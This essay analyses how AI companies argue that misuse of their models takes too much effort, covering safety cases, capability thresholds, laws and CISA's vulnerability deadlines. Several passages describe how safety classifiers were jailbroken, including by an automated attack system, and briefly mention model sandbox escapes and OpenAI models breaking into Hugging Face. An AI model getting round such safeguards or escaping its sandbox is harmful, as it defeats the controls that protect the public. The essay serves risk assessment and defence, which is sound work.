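Both worlds have one successful attack about every 41 years. If AI removed every obstacle, the first would have ten successful attacks a year and the second still only one every 12 years, unless easier attacks also tempted more people to try. We can't distinguish these worlds by counting successful attacks, but we could by counting failed ones, because over 30 years there would be about 300 attempts in the first world and two or three in the second. Some failures leave no trace, especially early ones, so a short list of known attempts would be weak evidence that few people try.

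Waiting for more data will not help much either. With Righetti's baseline of 0.15 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without an epidemic is 98.5 per cent. With AI coaching, the annual risk is seven times higher, but the chance is still 90 per cent. A decade without an epidemic would therefore be weak evidence that AI had made no difference.

The sceptics' case for a low starting probability is therefore reasonable, but the small number of past attacks gives them little basis for saying that it will stay low. More trials would narrow the uncertainty about skill, which is why AI companies use such studies when they set biological thresholds. The number of people who would try is harder to study, but a defender can judge a safeguard without knowing it. Whether few or many people try, cutting the chance of passing one stage from 0.3 to 0.03 prevents nine in ten of the attacks that would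 otherwise succeed, provided that attackers cannot find a way around the safeguard.

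## Safety cases: arguing that misuse takes too much effort

AI companies that release a capable model usually argue that criminals cannot get enough dangerous help from it. A safety case is the formal version of this argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the British Ministry of Defence's definition, in which a safety case argues that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". For misuse, the environment includes the attackers and their tools.

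### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until evidence can support each. Suppose a reactor operator claims that the core will stay cool during a power cut. That claim depends on two narrower ones: that the backup generators will start, and that no single flood or fire can stop them all. Test records support the first, and site drawings support the second. The operator then explains why the two together are enough, and a critic can attack the argument at any point.

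Nuclear power and aviation used safety cases long before AI companies did. Engineers there can measure many failure rates, or at least find an upper bound on them. If a generator starts in all of 3,000 tests, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 starts. When no test fails, the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test for that long, so manufacturers test the parts, combine the rates and look for causes that could disable several parts at once. The method works because equipment does not change how it fails in response to test results, whereas attackers can use what they learn to find new ways around safeguards.

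### From reactors to AI models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketched a safety case for the most advanced AI models. It was based on an "inability argument", an idea credited to an earlier paper by Clymer and others. The argument is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer lists dangerous abilities and provides evidence that the model has none of them. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that their sketch would be sufficient, even for near-future models.

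*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to cyber attacks. The template lists ways a model could contribute to an attack, sets out test tasks that stand in for each, specifies the test conditions and connects the results to the main claim. Developers were already running such tests, but they mostly didn't spell out how they got from a test score to the conclusion that a model was safe.

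Companies now publish long but looser arguments of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February and meant to come out every three to six months, covers what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. It rated the models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the August edition makes a formal argument about models that pursue bad goals and a less formal one about weapons.

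Outside checks on these reports are partial. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research (METR, 2026) but not its section on weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review, but had not done so for the August edition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

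### "The model cannot help enough"

An inability argument has to compare the model with the tools people already have, because a model that only repeats a library book adds no risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that reports by red teams, the testers who try to get harmful output from a model, rarely include measurements of what people could do with ordinary tools such as web search.

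The result can depend on which tools the comparison group uses. In a planning exercise that Anthropic ran, people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent and people with only the internet scored 25 per cent, a ratio of 2.5. If the comparison group had used a rival's model and scored 50 per cent, the ratio would have been only 1.3. If each new model is compared with the best tool already available, a series of models could pass while the danger grew. Five models that each raised an attacker's chance of success by 30 per cent would together raise it to 3.7 times its original level. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) avoids this by comparing attackers who use the model with attackers who have only the tools of 2023.

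How much effort misuse takes also depends on the attacker. When AISI tested 14 models for help with fraud, it considered non-technical people, skilled individuals and organised groups separately. The distinction matters just as much for weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell below its threshold for helping to make novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

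*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mostly on the model's poor strategic judgement and weak ideas in tests run by people. Later models may not have those weaknesses. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models went from apprentice-level cyber security tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones in 2025. An inability case written in 2023 would have been out of date by 2025.

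For expert teams, Anthropic also relies on few of them trying. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the August estimates for each potential attacker: a 1 to 10 per cent chance of an attempt, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that the attempt produces a weapon, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, on purpose or by accident. Multiplying these gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500. Ten such attackers would give between one in 20,000 and one in 50, which matches the range Mowshowitz reports.

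He objects that Anthropic thinks secret weapons programmes probably exist, so some states have already made the attempt. This matters because a single state that is certain to try would carry a risk of up to one in 50 per decade, as much as ten possible attackers at the top of the range.

### "The safeguards make misuse too laborious"

Once a model can help with an attack, its developer has to argue that the safeguards make that help too hard to get. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how to quantify this argument. AISI presents the work in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* and explains that it aims to link safeguard measurements to decisions about releasing a model.

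The attackers in the example are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work. The main claim is that the AI assistant does not add more expected harm than a threshold, T. It depends on three narrower claims: only one route to harm matters, the safeguards keep the risk on that route below T, and the safeguards stay in place. The evidence for the safeguards comes from four steps:

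1. Experts write a set of harmful requests like those an attacker would need to make.
2. A paid red team tries to get the model to fulfil them. The developer records how many each tester obtains against the hours spent, and grades every answer against what the unprotected model would give.
3. A separate team estimates how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds this time.
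4. The developer combines and extends the testers' curves to estimate how much extra time an attacker needs for any number of answers.

Risk then follows from a formula:

expected harm a year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the harm from a successful one. The chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds is p(t), and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The integral averages the chance of success over attempts of different lengths. Safeguards shift p(t) to the right, so an attacker needs more time to reach the same chance of success. The developer calculates the harm with and without the AI assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

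Suppose that 100 people a year start working on an attack and that half of those still working give up each month. Each person who finishes has a one in ten chance of causing £100 million of harm. The work takes eight months with ordinary tools. With an unprotected AI model it takes two months, and the attacker needs one answer a day, or 60 in total. Safeguards add two days of effort per answer, or four months in all. In the last row of the table, this added effort falls tenfold, to about five hours per answer.

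| | Time needed | Attackers who last that long | Expected harm a year | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 8 months | 0.4% | £3.9 million | – |
| Model without safeguards | 2 months | 25% | £250 million | £246 million |
| Model with safeguards | 6 months | 1.6% | £15.6 million | £11.7 million |
| Safeguards, effort reduced tenfold | 2.4 months | 19% | £189 million | £186 million |

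If the threshold is £20 million of added harm, the developer can release the model with its safeguards. When the effort needed for misuse falls tenfold, the added harm rises 16-fold, to nine times the threshold. The safeguards work by delaying attackers until they give up, so removing 3.6 months of delay lets 12 times as many finish.

The numbers in the table are invented. Real ones would be hard to find, especially for how long attackers are willing to work. Clymer and colleagues would get them by surveying experts, and they call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. If every attacker were willing to work for a year, all of them would finish in every row, so the safeguards would prevent nothing.

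### What the testers' hours leave out

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their formula. They concede that some are false but think developers can choose cautious versions of each. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, although more people may try if attacks become easier, as in the biological models.

The estimate also assumes that the testers are at least as good as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the average novice, have the same resources and earn large bonuses for success, which makes the estimate cautious as long as the attackers are novices. But the five cases of possible biological misuse that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved researchers, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. An expert might need ten answers instead of 60, and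 the safeguards in the example would then add 20 days instead of 120.

Testing can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. In an early test of Anthropic's classifiers, AI systems that screen questions and answers, testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. The generator's rule would put the rate below one success per 1,000 hours. In a later public challenge against a different version, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, and four of them got past on all eight, taking 50 hours on average. The rule assumes that future attempts resemble past ones, but testers learn, and a new group may include better ones.

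Anthropic has also published good evidence that the effort falls after release. In October 2026 it reported that an automated system for attacking its biological classifiers had matched or beaten the best human entry in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. The system did this in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifier. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty took weeks to months. A drop from three weeks to two days is about tenfold, so the last row of the table is realistic. These are calendar times, not hours of labour. Few criminals could build such a system today, but it automates work that the safety case relies on being slow.

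The safeguards also change. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Even if the new version is just as strong, the hours it took to bypass the old one are no longer direct evidence of how long a bypass would take now.

The formula also treats attempts as independent, but they are not if one person's method spreads to others. A tester's 50 hours are an estimate of the effort needed by the first person to find a method. For everyone who gets it afterwards, the effort may be close to zero, in which case the harm in the example returns to £246 million. Anthropic tries to buy such methods first. Its highest bounty rose from $26,000 in 2025 to $45,000 in early 2026, which is more than a novice with $30,000 could pay. But someone who sold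 the same method to two novices for $25,000 each would still earn more than the bounty. Anthropic replies that the seller would have to find buyers who would not claim the bounty themselves, and that buying on the black market risks detection. That argument is reasonable while methods are scarce, but automation could make them plentiful.

Finally, the testers measure the effort needed to get through the safeguards, but some people may be able to go around them. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's later search found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company raised its February risk rating from very low to low. In the example, if only four attackers in 100 had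 such access, the added harm would exceed £20 million, however many hours the testers had needed.

### Monitoring, repair and expiry

Defenders of effort-based cases accept that the effort required for misuse can change. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working after release, and want the developer to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold T. In their simulation, the risk took three months to reach T after a universal jailbreak appeared, which left time to act.

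The margin exists because the attack is slow. In the example, an attacker who starts on the day the safeguards fail needs two months, but one who is already halfway through needs only another month. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too long for the developer to take to respond if a jailbreak lets somebody cause large-scale harm within days. If AI also speeds up the rest of the attacker's work, the developer has to respond faster.

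Repairs can be quick in tests but have been slower in practice. In a 2025 test, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though releasing it could take days. It also blocked more harmless biology questions. The February report says that jailbreaks found privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped".

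Monitoring has a mixed record as well. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and by February 2026 it knew of none. But a company's knowledge of jailbreaks depends on who is looking for them, and Mowshowitz noted from the August report that AISI was much better at finding new ones than Anthropic's other channels. The contractor platforms had no effective monitoring, because the setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped flagged messages from being recorded.

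Anthropic's prediction is also reassuring only if attackers need weeks of advice. If one long session were enough, one day of access could be as useful as permanent access. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely but says it would have less confidence in its safeguards if it were true.

A safety case can state what would make it no longer valid. Anthropic's 2025 report listed several warning signs, including changes in how long attackers need access to a model or in the number of potential attackers, and evidence that jailbreaks are worth more than the bounty offered for them. After a significant change, the company would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. It would also review the whole argument at least once a year. These conditions are sensible, but few include a numerical threshold, so it is hard for outsiders to tell when one has been met.

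The formula can give a threshold for reviewing the safety case. In the example, the added harm reaches £20 million when the effort per answer falls from two days to 1.7, so the developer could promise a review as soon as testers need less than 1.7 days. That 15 per cent margin is very thin when automated testing can cut the time tenfold. For the case to still hold after a tenfold fall, the effort would need to start at about 17 days per answer.

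None of this works for open-weight models. According to AISI, once the weights are public, the developer can no longer realistically screen users' messages, control access or maintain the safeguards, and users can train away the model's refusals. A developer who wants to publish the weights must rely mainly on the inability argument, which has to stay true for as long as people keep copies.

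## AI companies' capability thresholds

A company needs to argue that its safeguards make misuse too laborious only if its model could do serious harm without them. To identify such models, AI companies set capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such policies. Each threshold describes what a model can do, but companies choose it by judging which abilities would make a catastrophe more likely, and that judgement can go out of date when attacks get cheaper.

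### Ability as a stand-in for risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguished capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A risk threshold sets the acceptable risk directly, for example by limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

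A company can find out within weeks whether a model writes working exploits, before anyone outside has used it. But the chance that somebody will misuse the model depends on people the company cannot observe. Past records help little with new dangers, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that some harms may need significant safeguards even though they have never happened.

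The step from ability to risk still needs more than a test result. For one type of attack,

expected harm a year = A × n × p × x

where A is the number of attackers, n is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and x is the harm from a success. Testing a model mainly gives information about p, for one kind of attacker. Anyone who draws a conclusion about risk from the test is also assuming something about A, n and x.

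### The thresholds in force

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April 2026, and OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The table summarizes their thresholds.

| | Cyber attacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
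| Anthropic | None | Lower: significant help for people with basic technical training. Higher: replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Being able to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI | High: removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carrying out novel attacks from a general goal | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats. Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or doing all the work without people | High: as useful as a good mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research |
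| Google | The minimum ability with which a model could cause severe harm | The same, plus a lower "tracked" level for significant harm | Speeding up AI research so much that society manages AI risks less well, plus a lower tracked level |

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level it also requires them during development, and its framework calls for halting development until they have been specified. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

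Each policy's wording includes a judgement of likelihood. Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that their users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Its higher biological threshold refers to scarce expertise "that is currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons. OpenAI links its High biological threshold to a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks. Google's levels mark a "heightened risk of severe harm". When Google decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, the factors it considers include the "historical incidence and severity of related events", a base rate that can change over time.

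None of these phrases comes with a number. A rise from one chance in a million to one in 100,000 multiplies the probability by ten. A rise from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent multiplies it by only 1.5, but adds more than 500 times as much probability. Either could count as "significantly more likely", so a company that set a risk threshold would have to choose which kind of increase matters.

### Twenty thousand small break-ins

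An invented example shows which attacks the thresholds miss. In the second column, AI agents let each criminal attack 20 times as many victims, and the number of criminals doubles because the work is easier. Each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before.

| | Before AI agents | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts by each attacker in a year | 10 | 200 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 5% |
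| Successful attacks in a year | 500 | 20,000 |
| Average loss | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total loss in a year | $100 million | $4 billion |

Losses rise 40-fold without any attacker gaining a new skill. The NCSC reported a similar pattern in autumn 2026, when attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough but used familiar weaknesses.

The companies mostly have much larger disasters in mind. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The year's loss in the example is at most 2 per cent of that sum, and the loss from one break-in is about a millionth of it. OpenAI also tracks only dangers whose severe harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which may exclude losses that build up victim by victim. However, its High cyber threshold covers this kind of ability because it includes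 scaling up the volume of existing attacks. A model that enabled the attacks in the second column could therefore reach the threshold, but the safeguards would only have to minimise the risk of severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

Most biological thresholds also specify a type of attacker. OpenAI's High level concerns novices with a basic technical background. Anthropic's lower level concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and its higher level concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends building scenarios around a particular attacker, the stages of the attack and the bottlenecks where AI would help. Specifying an attacker makes testing possible, since nobody can measure how much AI helps attackers in general. But the criminals in the example were already competent and AI only saved them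 time, so a test of whether novices could now break in might detect no effect.

OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses those of 2023 for its higher biological threshold. OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously achieve it at that scale or for that cost. This wording covers the example and is the clearest recognition of falling costs in the three policies.

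Google also considers other companies' models, reasoning that if they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Suppose four companies' models are equally useful to the criminals in the example. If any one company withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to the other three, so each company could truthfully report that its model added almost nothing, even though the four together add $3.9 billion a year.

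Anthropic has partly addressed the combined risk from several companies' models. Its risk reports cover all its publicly released models, and it promises to acknowledge significant risks even when its own models contribute little to them. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparison with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, but neither can make competitors withdraw their models. Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a good reason for common rules, but it does not reduce the combined risk.

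### Catastrophe in California and Europe

Company policies influenced the first laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

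The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model evading its developer's or user's control; or a model carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The 20,000 break-ins would fall outside the definition because each costs about $200,000, even though they cost $4 billion in total. If criminals directed the agents closely, the attacks would also fail the human oversight condition.

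Attack campaigns do not always divide clearly into separate incidents. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a single attacker who reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations in early 2026, compromising hundreds of servers in under two months and taking hundreds of millions of citizens' records. A regulator could treat this as one incident or nine. The argument for a single-incident rule is that it limits companies' duties and keeps ordinary crime out of a law about disasters. But if attackers can repeat a small crime thousands of times, the rule excludes a kind of harm that AI is especially likely to increase.

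The European Union defines systemic risk more broadly. Its AI Act covers serious effects that can spread at scale, including those on public health, safety and society, even if they do not come from a single incident. Under the accompanying code of practice, companies estimate the probability and severity of harm, and may express the result as a risk matrix. They then compare each model with risk tiers, which they define mainly by capability. The tiers must be measurable and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

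Many small attacks could count under the European definition, although each company still decides where its tiers begin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both Europe and California, gives California's single-incident figures as an example of a systemic risk. Its lowest cyber tier includes material help with known attack methods, for example in coordinated campaigns against several organisations. Automating and scaling such attacks falls under tier 2. Anthropic's main policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than the legal one, and the company covers SB 53 in a separate document.

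### What a threshold can trigger

OpenAI's experience with Astra is the best evidence for thresholds. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical cyber level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model whenever it was used as an agent.

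OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown both to the evidence about Astra and to the break-in at Hugging Face by other OpenAI models. The company stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, a considerable amount to devote to a danger that had not yet materialised.

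On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The model had scored perfectly on a standard test of exploit writing, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra broadly, having decided that its safeguards were sufficient (*Safety overview*, 2026).

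Because of the threshold, OpenAI acted 27 days before the public could use the model. A list of exploited flaws could not have prompted this, because a flaw is listed only after someone has exploited it. But the decision to release the model depended on its safeguards, and OpenAI both judged those safeguards and sold the model.

Astra also reached the top of OpenAI's scale, which has no cyber level above Critical. The top cyber tier in the company's European document has the same wording. A later model that made attacks ten times cheaper would therefore be in the same category as Astra. The UK's scale has the same fault, because its top band covers all events more likely than 25 per cent. The EU code requires OpenAI to have a further tier that Astra has not reached. The company said in August that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety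 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

Google's thresholds have a gap at the lower end. The company sharpened its critical levels to pick out the threats that need the strictest control (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added lower tracked levels. These cover weapons and autonomy but not cyber attacks, where a lower level would be most useful if AI's main effect is to multiply ordinary crime.

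### Deciding who gets the model

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had proved much better at building exploits. Its policy has no cyber threshold, so the decision did not depend on one. Access went to the members of Project Glasswing, mainly large technology companies, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

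Restricting access limits the attackers who can use the model to those who steal it or already work for a member, unlike a safeguard that refuses dangerous requests. Anthropic therefore did not have to estimate how many criminals would try. But the protection is temporary. IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and expected them to match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner.

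Whether seven months is long enough depends on how quickly patches reach users. In a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15 per cent installed patches monthly or more often. IAPS noted that Glasswing seemed to leave out large makers of industrial control systems, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. IAPS expected automated attacks to be opportunistic and to hit neglected systems. Small organisations benefit when a Glasswing member patches an operating system or browser they use, but much of their risk comes from old equipment and poorly configured systems, which Glasswing does little to fix.

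Other companies adopted similar restrictions. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions before giving access to more defenders. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first, Constantin reported in October (*Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, 2026).

The US government also began to influence releases. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June set up a voluntary framework under which officials could see leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Information reported that in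 early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials judge a model by its abilities, the likelihood of misuse or something else.

### Scarce experts

Anthropic's higher biological threshold depends partly on how scarce the relevant expertise is. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model for work on a biological weapon that would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists (a few hundred, for example). The weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

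The scarcity of experts protects against attacks. Suppose 300 people have the necessary skill and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to help. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26 per cent. If a model lets 30,000 less specialised scientists do the same work, and they are equally likely to be willing, somebody almost certainly will be. The threshold is meant to mark the point at which this protection disappears, so misjudging a model near it matters a great deal.

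Anthropic judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Kovacs (2026) covered the model's release that month in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. That doubt is reasonable because Anthropic had called its June judgement about Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones.

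The same difficulty arose with the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed that threshold, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It responded by publishing reports on the risk of sabotage without waiting for a clear answer. Similarly, OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out. Both practices reduce the harm from a wrong judgement near a threshold, but they do not help with harms for which nobody has set one.

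### Modelling the attackers instead

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to particular dangers that the company has named and can measure. OpenAI would presumably reply that it cannot test for a danger it has not defined, and it does keep a second list of abilities for further research. But requiring dangers to be measurable favours threats that resemble a test, such as breaking into a well-defended system, over a large number of routine frauds.

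*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from the French non-profit SaferAI, contains nine models of different kinds of attack. Each estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. Human experts, and language models simulating them, convert AI systems' scores on two security tests into estimates of these quantities. A computer then draws many random values from the estimates to produce a range of possible losses.

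In the break-in example, this approach would attribute the 40-fold rise to twice as many attackers each making 20 times as many attempts, while a test of success rates would show no change. It also shows which safeguards would help, such as making each attempt less likely to succeed or limiting how many attempts one account can make.

The weakness of this approach is its inputs. Experts have been badly wrong about AI's effects before. For example, they overestimated how much it would help novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Test scores also stop being informative once models reach the maximum, as Astra did on exploit writing. No test of a model can show how many people will use it for crime, so estimates of the number of attackers and attempts need checking against counts of real victims.

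Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and even rough estimates can help with this. Each attempt in the example costs victims $10,000 on average (5 per cent of $200,000). A company that wanted to keep the added losses below $1 billion a year would therefore need to keep additional attempts below 100,000 a year. It could look for them in its own records of misuse, but it would miss attempts it failed to detect and attempts made with other companies' models.

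## Decision rules that ask yes-or-no questions

Companies struggle to estimate how many attacks an AI model will enable, and forecasts of which flaws attackers will use depend on past attacks. Some defenders have therefore stopped estimating a likelihood for each flaw and instead use the answers to a few simple questions to decide how soon to repair it. The best-known method of this kind is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) published in 2019. In June 2026 CISA based repair deadlines for US civilian agencies on SSVC.

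### Why SSVC has no score

Spring, Hatleback and colleagues designed SSVC to avoid some of the problems with CVSS (*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, 2019). One problem is that CVSS gives no clear guidance on how its scores should inform decisions, as *Blueprint*, a report from a US national laboratory, notes. A team that sees a 7.8 still has to invent a rule, such as repairing everything above 7.0 within a month.

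A published score is also the same for everyone. SEI stresses in its documentation that the people who deal with vulnerabilities are diverse, so it avoids one-size-fits-all solutions where practical.

SSVC replaces the score with a decision tree. The user answers one question at each branch and ends at an action. According to SEI's *Enumerating Action Priority*, "scheduled" means repairing the flaw during regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means repairing it at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary, and "immediate" can mean pausing the organisation's normal work.

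CISA published its own tree in 2022. Washington Technology's *CISA Issues vulnerability-management tools dependent on industry action* (2022) lists its five factors: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, how much the organisation's mission depends on the system, and how an attack would affect the public. Netzer's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) combines the last two into one rating of low, medium or high. Exploitation has three possible values, and control and automation have two each, so there are 36 combinations (3 × 2 × 2 × 3), each leading to an action such as Track, Attend or Act.

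The tree still includes facts about attackers, because exploitation and automation both affect how likely an attack is. It keeps those facts separate instead of combining them into a probability, so a reader can see which answer led to which action and dispute that answer.

### Sixteen combinations

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026, replacing a directive from 2021. Under the old directive, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), agencies had 14 days to repair a newer flaw on the KEV list and six months to repair an older one, regardless of where the affected system was. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites AI as one reason for the change, because attackers' use of it may leave defenders less time between a patch and an attack.

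Agencies now answer four questions about each flaw on each system:

- Exposure: can untrusted outsiders reach the system over a public network?
- KEV status: is the flaw on CISA's list?
- Automation: can attackers reliably automate everything from finding targets to exploiting the flaw?
- Technical impact: does a successful attack give total control, or only partial control?

The table below rearranges all 16 combinations, as reproduced in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* by CERT/CC, the SEI team that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities. "Check" means the agency must also investigate whether an attacker has already broken in.

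| | Partial control, not automatable | Total control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, on the KEV list | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |
| Exposed, not on the list | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not exposed, on the list | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Not exposed, not on the list | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

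Counting total control as a yes, a flaw with three or four yeses gets three days. A flaw with two yeses gets 14 days, unless those two are automatability and total control, in which case it gets 60. A flaw with one yes gets 14 days if it is listed and 60 if it is exposed or automatable. A flaw whose only yes is total control, or that has no yeses, can wait for the system's next major upgrade or rebuild.

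Some published summaries misstate the table. Tenable puts every listed flaw that gives total control in the three-day group, but the table allows 14 days if the flaw is neither exposed nor automatable. Tenable also says only flaws with no yes answers can wait for an upgrade. That leaves out internal flaws that give total control, which could be a large group.

For cheap attacks, the most important three-day deadline is the one for flaws that are not on the KEV list. If such a flaw is exposed, automatable and gives an attacker total control, the agency must act even if nobody has reported an attack. The 2021 directive covered only flaws that attackers had already used.

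### Two flaws listed on the same day

CISA added two web server flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list on 30 November 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. One is in Rejetto HFS, a program for sharing files through a web browser. A weak signing key lets an attacker forge a login session and run code on the server. The other flaw exposes information in TYPO3, a program for managing websites. CISA gave agencies three days to repair HFS and 14 days to repair TYPO3.

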